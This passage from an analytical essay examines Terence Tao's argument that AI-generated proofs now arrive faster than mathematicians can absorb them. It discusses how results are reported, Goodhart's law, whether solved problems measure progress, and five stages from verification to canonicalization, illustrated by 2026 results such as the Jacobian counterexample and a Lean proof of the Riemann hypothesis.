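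OpenAI's own releases show why it matters to disclose how many problems a model attempted. In the summer, the company published solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent the same budget on without finding a solution. In October, OpenAI reported 372 results from about 4,000 problems, a success rate of around 9%. Without the total, a reader could easily have assumed that the model solved most of what it tried. However, OpenAI published the prompts, and summaries of the model's attempts, for only ten of the proofs.

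Counting failed attempts also raises the cost of each October result about elevenfold, to between $1,000 and $11,000, if those attempts used as much computing as the successful ones. That is still modest compared with a mathematician's salary for months of work on a problem.

Other groups have begun to count failures from the start. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a test on open problems, launched in July, that runs each model four times on every problem with a fixed budget. Epoch AI adds a solution to its headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it. Jiang and colleagues propose a checklist for reporting AI results that covers computing, human intervention and outside review, and they warn against placing benchmark scores and solutions to open problems on a single scale.

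Better reporting of failed attempts would correct exaggerated ideas of how reliable the models are. The premise that proofs are now abundant would still hold, because people have to deal with the proofs that arrive, however many attempts failed. Errors in the published proofs would weaken the premise more, since a wrong proof gives people more to read without adding a result. But there are so many proofs that errors would have to be far more common than the early withdrawals suggest to make the premise false.

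### What has changed since the lecture

The largest batch of results came out three days before Tao spoke, so he already had the best evidence of how many proofs AI can produce. Events since then have mostly shown how difficult a problem AI can now solve. Williams reported that on the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's. Both proofs came from work with a mathematician at a competitor of OpenAI, which makes it harder to dismiss the October release as peculiar to one company.

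The November Riemann proof counts against Tao's premise in one respect. His definition includes proofs arriving faster than people can check them, but this proof shows that checking can keep up, even with 17 million lines, when the author supplies Lean code. As more authors do so, the shortage will shift from checking proofs to explaining and absorbing them. This narrows the premise but brings it closer to the part of Tao's argument that matters most to him.

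The supply of proofs is likely to grow. Tao observed on his slides that users increasingly need no special expertise to get solutions from AI, and OpenAI says it is working to release the model behind the October results. Until now, OpenAI's staff have chosen which problems to give the model. Once it is public, anyone with an account could use it to produce a new proof and send it to mathematicians.

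## Solved problems as a measure of mathematical progress

Whether a growing supply of proofs counts as progress depends on how well solved problems measure progress. Tao considers solving problems "only a proxy" for more valuable goals, but he wrote on his Caltech slides that the proxy was "largely accurate" before proofs became abundant. Someone could accept the first claim and still doubt the second.

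### The goals and why they rose together

As far as Tao knew, nobody had compiled an official list of the goals of mathematics, so in his August essay he offered a partial one:

- to solve unsolved problems, pure and applied
- to develop new theories, structures and techniques
- to understand the world
- to build and sustain a community of mathematicians
- to train successors and let them choose where the subject goes next
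- to add to a shared and cumulative body of knowledge
- to make lasting works of beauty

He argued that, in the past, progress on one of these goals usually brought progress on others. Solving a hard problem may require a new technique. Researchers then form a community around it, train students in it and write textbooks, and the theory turns out to have uses elsewhere. Prize committees and departments could therefore track one or two goals and leave the rest unstated. Solved problems were a convenient measure because they are the easiest of the goals to count.

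Tao gave no data for this correlation, and collecting any would be hard, since people mostly remember the solutions that led to something. But Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning startup, gives a good reason to expect it in his April 2026 essay *The fall of the theorem economy*. He argues that proving theorems is so difficult for human minds that people could make progress only by patiently building new concepts and getting used to thinking with them. If he is right, the goals advanced together because people had to gain understanding in order to reach a solution.

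### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law originated in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in a 1997 article about audits of British universities.

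Suppose a university hires mathematicians by counting their papers. At first the count is a fair guide to how much each applicant has discovered. Once applicants learn the rule, some split one theorem into three papers, which raises their count without adding any new mathematics. This can happen without AI, but Tao gave two reasons why AI is particularly likely to cause it.

His technical reason is that generative AI, which optimizes for the appearance of a good answer, is unusually good at finding where a measure differs from what it is meant to measure. The first batch of First Proof problems, in February, is an example. Bessis quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, who found that OpenAI did not know which of its own solutions were correct.

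Formal verification closes that gap, so Tao's technical reason explains bad proofs better than it explains correct ones that teach nobody anything. Another of Litt's observations is more useful for the correct ones. People who solved the First Proof problems often developed new objects and terminology along the way, while the models "usually just plow ahead".

The economic reason is that AI companies have a financial incentive to pursue achievements that are easy to demonstrate, quote and benchmark, and mathematicians had used the same kind of achievements as proxies for progress. Bessis came to a similar view as an entrepreneur. He could not understand why startups in AI for mathematics were, according to rumour, raising hundreds of millions of dollars, when pure mathematics is a tiny market and a Millennium prize pays only one million. The fundraising made sense to him only as a pitch to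 investors that a company that had mastered chess and Go would now "solve mathematics".

OpenAI's decision to spend several million dollars on Navier–Stokes and leave the prize unclaimed fits this account, though it would also fit a company that wanted to find out what its agents could do. The economic reason doesn't require bad motives. Bessis thought none of the labs had done anything evil over First Proof, because once the problems were public, each had to compete or risk being outclassed.

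Even if "excessive optimization" drives the goals apart, as Tao warned, mathematics does not have to do worse on any of them. Litt (2026) argued in *A beginning for mathematics* that human understanding can deepen even as the production of interesting mathematics depends on it less and less. He also thought it plausible that understanding would stall if academic mathematics did not adapt. Tao did not specify how much is excessive, either in his essay or in his post on the lecture, where he blamed an "excessive emphasis" on automated problem-solving.

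### An invented example

A small calculation with invented figures shows what the answer depends on. Its unit of understanding is also invented, since nobody knows how to measure understanding.

Suppose a budget pays for 100 researcher-years, which yield 50 solutions worth 2 units of understanding each, or 100 units in total. The funder then moves half the budget to AI. The remaining researchers produce 25 solutions, worth 50 units. The AI produces 5,000 solutions, but each is worth only 0.005 units, or 25 units in total.

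| How the budget is spent | Solutions by people | Solutions by AI | All solutions | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on researchers | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 units |
| Half on AI, at 0.005 units per AI solution | 25 | 5,000 | 5,025 | 75 units |
| Half on AI, at 0.01 units per AI solution | 25 | 5,000 | 5,025 | 100 units |

Solutions have increased a hundredfold, and understanding has fallen by a quarter. A funder who looked only at solutions would move the other half of the budget too, and understanding would drop to 50. Nine days after the lecture, Maggi (2026) described a similar future in *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics*. In his "dark age", scientific output increases spectacularly in the short term while independent human science suffers.

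The loss disappears if each AI solution yields 0.01 units of understanding instead of 0.005, and at 0.02 units the shift would raise understanding to 150. The threshold is 0.01 regardless of the size of the shift, because each researcher-year the funder gives up would have produced 1 unit and is replaced by 100 AI solutions. People who disagree about whether AI solutions are good for mathematics may have different estimates in mind of how much understanding each solution yields.

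The threshold is only a two-hundredth of the value of a human solution, but the AI proofs could still fall short of it. If an AI proof is worth nothing until somebody digests it, and 2 units afterwards, mathematicians would have to digest 25 of the 5,000 to break even. In the example nobody has time to do so, because the remaining researchers are busy with their own 25 solutions. If they stopped finding proofs and only digested them, they would have to digest 50 to restore the original 100 units. That is one per researcher-year, twice the rate at which they used to solve problems.

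*Thinking Hard Above AI* (Bumpus, 2026) describes asking ChatGPT to prove a lemma, a minor result needed for a larger one, which it did right away. Bumpus then spent most of a day looking for an argument that would make the lemma obvious. This took about as long as working through the ugly proof by hand would have, but he came away understanding the result much better. If this were typical, AI would make each solution more valuable without much changing the number of solutions people can absorb. But this is only one lemma, and Bumpus chose to spend the day on it.

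Around the time of the lecture, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found Chair44, the first single shape known to fill three-dimensional space only in patterns that never repeat. Ioannis Tsiokos, who had prompted the model, shared a 61-page paper and said he understood the intuitive geometric argument but not the mathematics. Stange and Harriss recount that Chaim Goodman-Strauss then condensed the argument into eight pages built around one diagram. Chair44 is surely worth far more than a hundredth of a unit. But an expert took it up because it was striking, and the calculation depends on the value of the average solution, including those nobody reads.

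The comparison also depends on the price of each AI solution. If a researcher-year costs $150,000, each AI solution in the example costs $1,500. That is near the bottom of the $1,000 to $11,000 range that the October release suggests once failed attempts are counted. At $11,000 each, the same money would buy about 680 solutions, and each would have to yield about 0.07 units to break even.

A more basic objection to the example is that OpenAI, not a mathematics department, paid for the October release. If the money comes from elsewhere and all the researchers stay in their posts, understanding starts at 100 units and any AI solution of positive value adds to it. The budget is therefore better read as expert attention, which the companies can use up without paying for it. DeMillo and Lipton make attention central to their attack on the release in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). In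 1979, with Alan Perlis, they had argued that people come to believe a theorem only after they have read, criticised, generalised and absorbed it. They now call the 722 manuscripts "industrial pollution" and predict that readers will not be able to separate signal from noise fast enough to keep up.

Calling the papers pollution implies that they have negative value, since each extra one makes the good ones harder to find. That seems too harsh as an average for a release that included some major results, but it may well be right for the thousandth paper that an expert has no time to read. The value of an AI solution therefore probably falls as the number of solutions rises, which the example doesn't take into account.

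### Whether the proxy was ever accurate

Several mathematicians think that solved problems were already a bad measure of progress and that AI has exposed this. Collas (2026) calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding. On this view, people already confused the two, and AI "called a bluff". Matilde Marcolli, a mathematician at Caltech, goes further, according to Stange and Harriss's summary. She holds that the big theorems were never the point, and that the community chose to value them and could choose differently.

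Bryna Kra, a mathematician who commented on an early version of Tao's congress lecture, argued in a post on 13 September that the old measure had worked well. Deep theorems used to be scarce and difficult, she wrote, so they were a reliable sign of deep thought, and positions and prizes came to depend on them.

Kra claims that whoever proved a deep theorem had thought deeply. Tao needs the broader claim that mathematicians as a group came to understand more as problems were solved. One claim can be true without the other, and the best evidence for this comes from William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982.

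Thurston's essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" (1994) was partly a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised him for never publishing the full proof of a major theorem. Thurston thought mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems was only part of the answer. In his view, mathematicians were not trying to fill "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs".

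Thurston illustrated this with his own first subject, foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers like the pages of a book. As a young man he proved dramatic theorems about them faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised students to stay away because Thurston was cleaning it out, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

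Thurston thought interesting questions remained, and he blamed the way he had written his results, which only readers who shared his background could follow. He had also assumed that his colleagues wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and earn some credit. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his way of thinking, and that field grew.

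Humans found every solution in this episode, and each showed deep thought, as Kra describes. Solved problems were a good proxy for the solver's depth of thought, but they failed as a proxy for the field's health decades before AI could prove theorems. The episode is one man's account of two fields, and foliations might have gone out of fashion anyway. Still, it weakens Tao's claim that the proxy was "largely accurate" and supports his worry, because it shows that a rapid run of solutions can drive people away.

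David Bessis describes a milder failure of this measure in his own career. He is known for settling a classical problem in his area, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, but he thinks his better work was a pair of definitions in a preprint he never submitted to a journal. One of those definitions supplied the "magic ingredient" for the conjecture, so the solution was evidence of a new idea. But the credit went to the solution, and he calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions.

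He never wrote down his favourite theorem, which he announced in a remark on the last slide of his last invited conference talk. Because he had claimed the result, nobody else had an incentive to write it up. Tao's incentive gap therefore existed before AI, though one person can create only a limited number of these gaps in a career.

In "What is good mathematics?" (2007), Tao described the problem without using the idea of proxies. He listed some twenty qualities that good mathematics can have, including good problem-solving, theory, exposition and taste, and declined to rank them. He wrote that a field that pursues one quality too far can become a collection of unrelated problems solved by ad hoc methods, fill up with conjectures that nobody can prove, or keep polishing proofs of classical results without finding new ones. It may look busy in the short term and then fail to attract young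 mathematicians.

Tao's 2007 essay supports what he later argued about blind optimization, but in it he warns equally against too little problem-solving. A profession that rewarded only elegant explanations of old theorems would fail by the essay's standards as surely as one that rewarded only solutions.

### Problem-solvers and theory-builders

Some mathematicians would not accept that solving problems is a means to understanding. In "The Two Cultures of Mathematics" (2000), Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, asked readers whether the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, or the point of understanding mathematics is to become better at solving problems. He thought most mathematicians would see some truth in both statements but lean toward one, and the choice roughly separates theory-builders from problem-solvers.

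Someone who prefers the second statement would say that Tao has the proxy backwards, because understanding was the means to solutions, which AI has made easier to get. This preference is the main reason "only a proxy" claims too much. Other writers have at least treated solutions as a goal. Silicon Reckoner's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* presents an argument that assumes settling recognised open questions is "a central goal" of mathematics.

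Tao does not share the disdain some theory-builders have for problems. *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*, a post on the mathematician Michael Harris's blog Silicon Reckoner, recalls an old online exchange in which Tao represented the "problem-solving culture". The opposite style was that of Alexander Grothendieck, who built general theories until the theorem he wanted followed almost by itself.

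Gowers's defence of the problem-solvers helps to explain why some solutions are worth more than others when nobody understands them. He argued that in combinatorics, the study of finite structures, the important ideas are usually general principles rather than precisely stated theorems. One of his examples is the number of guests a party needs to guarantee that k of them all know each other or k are all strangers. In 1947 Paul Erdős proved that this number is greater than 2^(k/2) by showing that if acquaintances are random, a party of that size can avoid both. Few people needed that bound, but his method of proving that something exists by showing that a random choice can produce it transformed the subject.

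If a machine had certified Erdős's bound in Lean code that nobody could read, combinatorics would have gained almost nothing. By contrast, number theorists can use the October result on the zeros of the zeta function without reading its 199-page proof. They have long proved theorems that assume no zeros lie in a certain region, and they can now drop some of those assumptions. The number in the invented example therefore varies by field, and is probably lowest where the ideas are in the proofs and highest where other people are waiting to use the statement.

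A statement seems most clearly valuable on its own when it has a practical application. Bessis would find it rational to spend $10 billion on computing to solve the equations of plasma containment if it brought fusion power closer, even if nobody understood the solution for another century. He would not say the same of the Riemann hypothesis. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that thousands of years of intellectual history show that usefulness and understanding are inseparable, because people who lack the understanding cannot work out what they need to know. The plasma engineers might get a correct answer to the wrong question. That risk is serious when the question is new, but much smaller when engineers have known for years exactly which equation they need to solve.

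### Problems that nobody could fake

Bessis wants to replace the old system, but he also gives the best defence of it. He writes that solving a big conjecture was a "cryptographic proof" of a genuine conceptual innovation. In cryptography, you can prove that you hold a secret key by answering a challenge that nobody could answer without it, so the person checking does not have to trust you. In this analogy, a famous conjecture is the challenge and the new concept is the key.

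Judging mathematicians by the theorems they prove made careers fairer. A committee that judges candidates by the depth of their ideas has to rely on taste, which tends to favour friends and fashionable schools. Bessis credits the emphasis on theorems with reducing arbitrariness and protecting mathematics from complacency and nepotism. One reader replied under his essay that the mathematicians he knew cared more about what a person brought to their intellectual community, though he added that this might be because he was not trying to settle old conjectures. The emphasis on theorems probably mattered most in competition for the best jobs, where the temptation to play favourites is also greatest.

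Mathematicians also used famous problems to test theories. Bessis quotes Peter Scholze, a 2018 Fields medallist known for his definitions, as saying that it is impossible to find the right definitions "by pure thought". A mathematician needs problems on which progress will require a new concept. Without such problems, a school of mathematicians could keep admiring its own definitions indefinitely, and no outsider could show that they led nowhere.

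AI has weakened solved problems as evidence of a mathematician's ideas much more than as a test of new theories. Presenting a solution to a conjecture no longer proves that a mathematician had an idea, because an AI may have found it. But a new theory should still make a hard problem easier, even if the problem has already been solved. When a theorem has an ugly machine proof, mathematicians can test a theory by checking whether it yields a short one. This test is less strict than it used to be, because the theory's author already knows the answer and can build towards it.

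Even before AI, solving a problem was not always evidence of a new concept. Bessis believes that the existing literature contains a huge stock of results that would follow from connecting what is already there, which he calls the "Overhang". A typical mathematician has read a few hundred papers out of millions, so many human solutions must have come from noticing a connection. AI, trained on the whole literature, is in a good position to find the rest. Such connections can be very valuable. Bessis discovered that the definition he was proudest of was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant branch of algebra, and he still regards the discovery as the high point of his career.

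He suggests that mathematicians stop being afraid of subjective judgement in hiring and awarding prizes. He points out that when Descartes connected algebra to geometry, and when Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, their contemporaries could see that something major had happened. But those are among the clearest cases in four centuries. A committee choosing between two good postdocs has no evidence that clear, and any replacement for solved problems as a measure of progress will have to work for that kind of decision too.

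In April Bessis also imagined a "nuclear scenario" in which, within a year, an AI lab would spend a few billion dollars on the Riemann hypothesis and produce a Lean proof two million lines long. Mathematicians would struggle to explain why this was not a defeat. He did not expect exactly that to happen, but the proof arrived seven months later and was 17 million lines long. Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, asked whether anyone would ever understand it. Under the old rules, no result would have been stronger evidence that somebody had had a great new idea. Mathematicians cannot yet tell whether the proof contains such an idea, because they have no readable account of it.

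## From a correct proof to shared knowledge

A verified proof may still lack a readable account, among other things. In his August essay, Tao tried to write down what mathematicians want from problem-solving. He found a flaw in his first answer and kept revising until he had a chain of five stages. He noted that only the first stage had ever been an explicit goal of the community.

### Five versions of the goal

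The first version of the goal was to solve as many unsolved problems as possible. Mathematicians knew long before AI that this was inadequate, because pursuing it alone produces many wrong solutions to famous problems. The second version therefore requires the solutions to be verified. Proof assistants help with this, and they also have a social benefit, because people can trust a formally verified proof without relying on its author's reputation or diligence.

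A long proof can be verified as correct even if nobody understands it, including the people who prompted the AI. By August the Erdős problems website had dozens of AI-generated submissions. Tao thought many of them were probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to check the proof and vouch for it. Several submitters had said they were not qualified to do so themselves. The third version also requires authors to communicate a result clearly enough for other mathematicians to understand it.

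A correct and readable paper can still have no effect if nobody builds on it. In the fourth version, mathematicians also have to digest the result, accept it and use it in their own work. Authors can help by describing their insights, false starts and what happened while they worked on the problem. AI tools reveal little about how they reached a solution, especially when the model is a company secret. Acceptance also depends on editors and referees, who work voluntarily and largely without credit. Tao would let journals use AI to flag submissions with missing attributions or incoherent writing, much as they already screen for plagiarism. But he doesn't believe journals can do without human referees, and he argues that authors and their tools can't win acceptance on their own.

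After publication, Tao wants key results to end up in textbooks, in the form that the next generation will learn. Mathematicians must first restate a result in its natural generality, connect it to related results and find the right proof, which is often not the first. The fifth version of the goal adds this step, which Tao calls canonicalization. For example, Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin independently proved the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out, in 1896. Donald Newman found a much shorter argument in 1980, and in 1997 Don Zagier presented a version of it in four pages. Tao considers canonicalization the slowest stage and the one least suited to AI, but also the most valuable, since many applications become feasible only after mathematicians have fully digested the theory behind them.

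### Natural friction

At the third stage, clear communication, Tao complained that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new ones, or even obscure them, although their spelling, grammar and formatting are close to flawless. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité who uses language models a lot in his research, made a similar complaint a week before the Caltech lecture. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) wrote that models spend several paragraphs on elementary details and hide the key point in a passing phrase.

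Better models may correct these faults. Tao also makes a more unusual claim, that a proof can be too slickly written. Suppose a proof has ten steps, nine of them routine and one that took its author a year. A human author usually leaves traces of the difficulty, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma, a change of notation or a paragraph that has clearly been redrafted. Tao calls these traces "natural friction". Readers can use them to see where to slow down and to pick up knowledge that people in the field rarely write down. Typos and bad organisation are artificial friction, and removing them does no harm. An AI that polishes the text may remove both kinds, making all ten steps look equally easy and the proof hard to learn from, even though it is easy to read.

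His example is a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, a Belgian analyst who won the Fields Medal in 1994. The essay reproduces the page with the notes Tao wrote on it when he was much younger and "very frustrated". Tao came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such texts, and in time he sought out Bourgain's papers.

This memory comes from an exceptional reader who persisted. Others may have given up on the same page, and Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that writing only insiders can follow may help drive people out of a field. The claim about slickness still seems right, because a reader with limited time needs to know which step to spend it on. A developer could provide some of this information by publishing which steps took a model the most attempts, although a step that is hard for a model may be easy for a person.

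Polished writing also makes errors harder to find. Idrissi worries that a model will slip in an extra assumption, or apply a theorem where it does not hold, amid a lot of sensible mathematics. He asks two or three other models to look for errors before he reads an argument critically himself, but he does not treat their agreement as confirmation because models tend to make related mistakes. A Lean proof removes this danger for the theorem, but someone still has to check that the accompanying prose describes the argument in the code.

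### An invented backlog

Tao predicted that proofs would pile up between the stages, which he called "proof indigestion". To see where they would pile up, suppose that each year AI systems and people generate 1,000 proofs, and that the community can verify 800, write up 200 in readable form, referee 100 and work ten into the definitive theory. The figures are invented, and there is no backlog at the start.

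| Stage | Yearly capacity | Proofs waiting for this stage after three years | The same, if generation doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 800 | 600 | 3,600 |
| Readable write-up | 200 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Refereeing | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Canonicalization | 10 | 270 | 270 |
| Finished | – | 30 | 30 |

Each queue grows by the difference between the capacities of the stages before and after it. For example, the community verifies 800 proofs a year and writes up 200, so the second queue grows by 600 a year, or 1,800 in three years. Of the 3,000 proofs generated in those three years, 30 have reached the end of the chain. If twice as many were generated, the extra 3,000 would join the first queue and 30 would still reach the end.

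Faster verification would not help either. If proof assistants could check everything, the 600 unverified proofs would join the queue for write-up, bringing it to 2,400. If AI could then write up everything too, 2,700 proofs would be waiting for referees, and the output would still be 30. Only more capacity at the last stage would raise output. At the present rate, mathematicians would need 27 years to clear the last queue, even if no new proofs joined it.

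A long queue at the end is not necessarily a failure, since most theorems have never belonged in textbooks and ten a year may be about right. The difficulty is then finding the ten that deserve inclusion. The example also treats the capacities as independent, although the same experts often referee papers and write textbooks. Tao points out that the literature was already growing, and referees were already overstretched, before modern AI arrived. Idrissi recalls that even five years ago the daily list of new papers contained far more than one person could absorb.

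The most important assumption is that the capacity to explain, referee and organise mathematics stays fixed. AI has already sped up generating and verifying proofs, and it may soon do this later work as well, in which case the queues would be temporary. The best available evidence on this is what happened to several results in 2026.

### The Jacobian counterexample

On 20 July Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, with work that led to the answer.

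The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. Some of these maps are locally invertible, meaning that different inputs close to each other always give different outputs. The conjecture states that such a map must also be invertible as a whole, so no two inputs anywhere share an output. The counterexample is a map given by three formulas in three variables. It is locally invertible because a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, and so never zero. But it sends three different points, including (0, 0, −1/4), to the same output.

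Anyone who knows calculus can check this with a short calculation. Versions in Lean and Isabelle, another proof assistant, appeared the same day. But the calculation doesn't show why the example works. The determinant could have contained 1,329 terms that vary from point to point, and they all cancel.

Other mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation. On 21 July, one day after the announcement, Tao posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new, rewriting the explanation with as little algebraic geometry as he could. The explanation starts with the map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. This map sends three different pairs to the cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), because any of the cubic's three linear factors can be paired with the product of the other two.

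Nearby pairs of factors are easier to tell apart. If you change the cubic slightly, its roots move only slightly, so you can recognise which root came from the linear factor, provided the quadratic does not share it. Tao imposed a condition that guarantees the factors share no root and fixes how any constant is split between them. The map is then locally invertible but typically sends three inputs to the same output, as a counterexample requires.

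The conjecture is about maps on ordinary space, but these pairs form a curved four-dimensional set, so one step remained. Tao reduced the set to three dimensions by allowing only certain cubics. For one kind of restriction, a polynomial change of variables turns the resulting set into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao called this a miracle. He verified it by algebra but wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation". He had used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations.

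In this case, AI did much of the discovery, and an expert with some help from AI explained almost all of it within a day. Digestion is unlikely to go much faster than this, because the counterexample fits on three lines, the conjecture was famous, and the explanation needs mostly classical algebra. Even so, *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, lists the coefficients in the formulas as an open problem, although Tao's construction produces them. The paper does explain which combinations of the variables appear.

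### Checking and re-proving

The earlier stages can take a lot of expert time. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Few papers receive that much attention. Assigning nine readers to each of the roughly 370 results in OpenAI's October release would require about 3,300 reviews.

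Also in October, OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying very large matrices. In November, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reported that outside researchers had re-proved the result. Jiang and colleagues distinguish three ways to reproduce a result: rebuilding the formal proof, rerunning the process that produced it, and reconstructing the argument independently. Only the last requires somebody to work out the mathematics again. A re-proof is therefore better evidence than a check that people have digested the result, at least if people did most of the work.

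### From one fluid equation to the next

The results on fluids show the same two authors at different stages. Alpöge and Buckmaster spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments into an acceptable form before releasing their September work on the Euler equations with an outside force. In a Mastodon post, Tao (2026) wrote that Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas to him by phone, "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities". Tao could then summarise the strategy in a paragraph. Alpöge and Buckmaster repeatedly add small, rapidly varying corrections to an existing flow, and the slower part of the flow amplifies each correction until it takes over. Tao learned this in a short conversation with somebody who understood the proof, and the unvouched submissions on the Erdős website have no such person to explain them.

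On 20 November the pair released proofs that singularities can form without outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed that day's results "in decreasing order" of how digested they were. The Euler proof, which Alpöge and Buckmaster wrote with Matei Coiculescu and heavy AI assistance, came first because people could read it. Tao called the Navier–Stokes paper, which also relied heavily on AI, "technically human-readable" but wrote that it needed more work to become a professionally written proof.

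Its general strategy was already clear to him, since it follows one of the paths experts had expected. The paper first uses a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proves rigorously that an exact solution lies close to it. A familiar strategy probably makes a proof much easier to digest, because experts know from the start what each part is for.

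Both papers came with Lean versions, and the same two experts led both projects. Both had a complete formal proof, strong AI tools and authors who know the field, but only one of the papers is readable so far. So by Tao's account, the Navier–Stokes proof had passed verification and was partway through the third stage on the day it came out.

### Five days with the Riemann proof

The last item on Tao's list was the Riemann proof, which existed only as Lean code. Eight days before its release, Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about such a proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove the stated theorem, and does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects each step?

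Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, was among those who had checked the code by the next day. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and published the results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Efforts to explain the proof began almost as fast. On 21 November Rubinstein also posted a 164-page guide to it, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and a 265-page version the next day. An illustrated online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), outlines the argument and divides it into 14 components. The hard part is proving an upper bound on certain weighted sums over the primes. A zero with real part greater than 1/2 would contradict that bound, so no such zero exists, and symmetry then rules out nontrivial zeros with real part less than 1/2. Mathematicians understand the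 steps after the bound well.

The bound itself draws on advanced number theory. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Rubinstein's guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from the bound, but it reduces the bound to thirteen numbered hypotheses and proves none of them outright. The Lean code proves the theorem, so this gap is in the explanation. Still, an expert working for two days with three AI systems produced a guide that leaves out most of what people would want to understand.

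On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. A more readable edition had 300,000 lines. By the next day the compact version had passed all of Rubinstein's checks, which included six different kernels. The shorter proof is some evidence against Tao's view that canonicalization is the stage least suited to AI, because finding a better proof is part of that stage. But the compact version would still fill about 1,500 pages at 50 lines a page, and a shorter proof is not necessarily more illuminating.

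People also contributed to this speed. Torres recounts that Alpöge had spent months guiding Claude, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Tao expected digestion to take some time but saw an advantage in having a human author who could help. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought distilling the ideas would take years. Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine predicted that if the code passed its checks, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. Acceptance would then come before digestion, whereas Tao's chain puts them in the same stage.

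### How far AI can take over the later stages

These cases give the objection more support than Tao's remark in the spring that digestion had "not budged" would suggest. By November, experts were using AI to write a readable paper on the Euler equations, draft a long guide to the Riemann proof and shorten that proof's code. People were also using AI to help with refereeing. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil put online a 940-page draft of a competing proof that Alessandro Masullo had written himself. According to Torres, people who read it with the help of AI needed only hours to report problems.

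In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (September 2026), Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that the AI systems he had worked with were already producing "beautiful new ideas". If he is right, people may have to learn new concepts from AI as well as find explanations for its calculations.

But every result that people digested quickly was famous and had experts who wanted to explain it. The submissions on the Erdős website are a better guide to what happens to an ordinary AI proof. The people who submitted them also had access to AI, but it did not enable them to vouch for their own work. AI made Tao, Buckmaster and Rubinstein faster at explaining mathematics, but all three were already experts. For most of the October release, no comparable expert has volunteered to explain the proofs.

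In November 2026, Tao told his Harvard audience that AI still could not write a good textbook, FAS Current reported. The remark fits Idrissi's experience that models show little ability to decide which results should organise even a single paper. A textbook author has to make such decisions for a whole subject, and no proof assistant can check them. Developers could instead test explanations on readers, for example by asking whether they can prove a variant of the theorem afterwards, though this would be slower and more expensive than running Lean. Because such tests are possible and AI has quickly passed other limits in mathematics, Tao's remark is good evidence about AI at the time but weak evidence about the years to come.

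The fourth stage is the hardest for AI to take over, because it happens in people's heads. Readers need time to understand even a perfect explanation, though AI tutors could reduce that time. In the invented backlog, if tutoring doubled referees' capacity, it would eliminate their queue but add 300 proofs to the last queue over three years, unless canonicalization sped up as well. Sahai expects that even the strongest researchers will soon know how it feels to be unable to keep up, and the essay's title calls for many more mathematicians.

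The objection is probably right about readable write-ups, and may be right about much of canonicalization. It would fully succeed only if AI systems could absorb mathematics for people. Someone who cares only about further theorems might accept this substitution, since a model can build on a proof that no person has read. Tao would not, because his goals include a community of mathematicians and a new generation that chooses the subject's direction.

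### Proofs that nobody can explain

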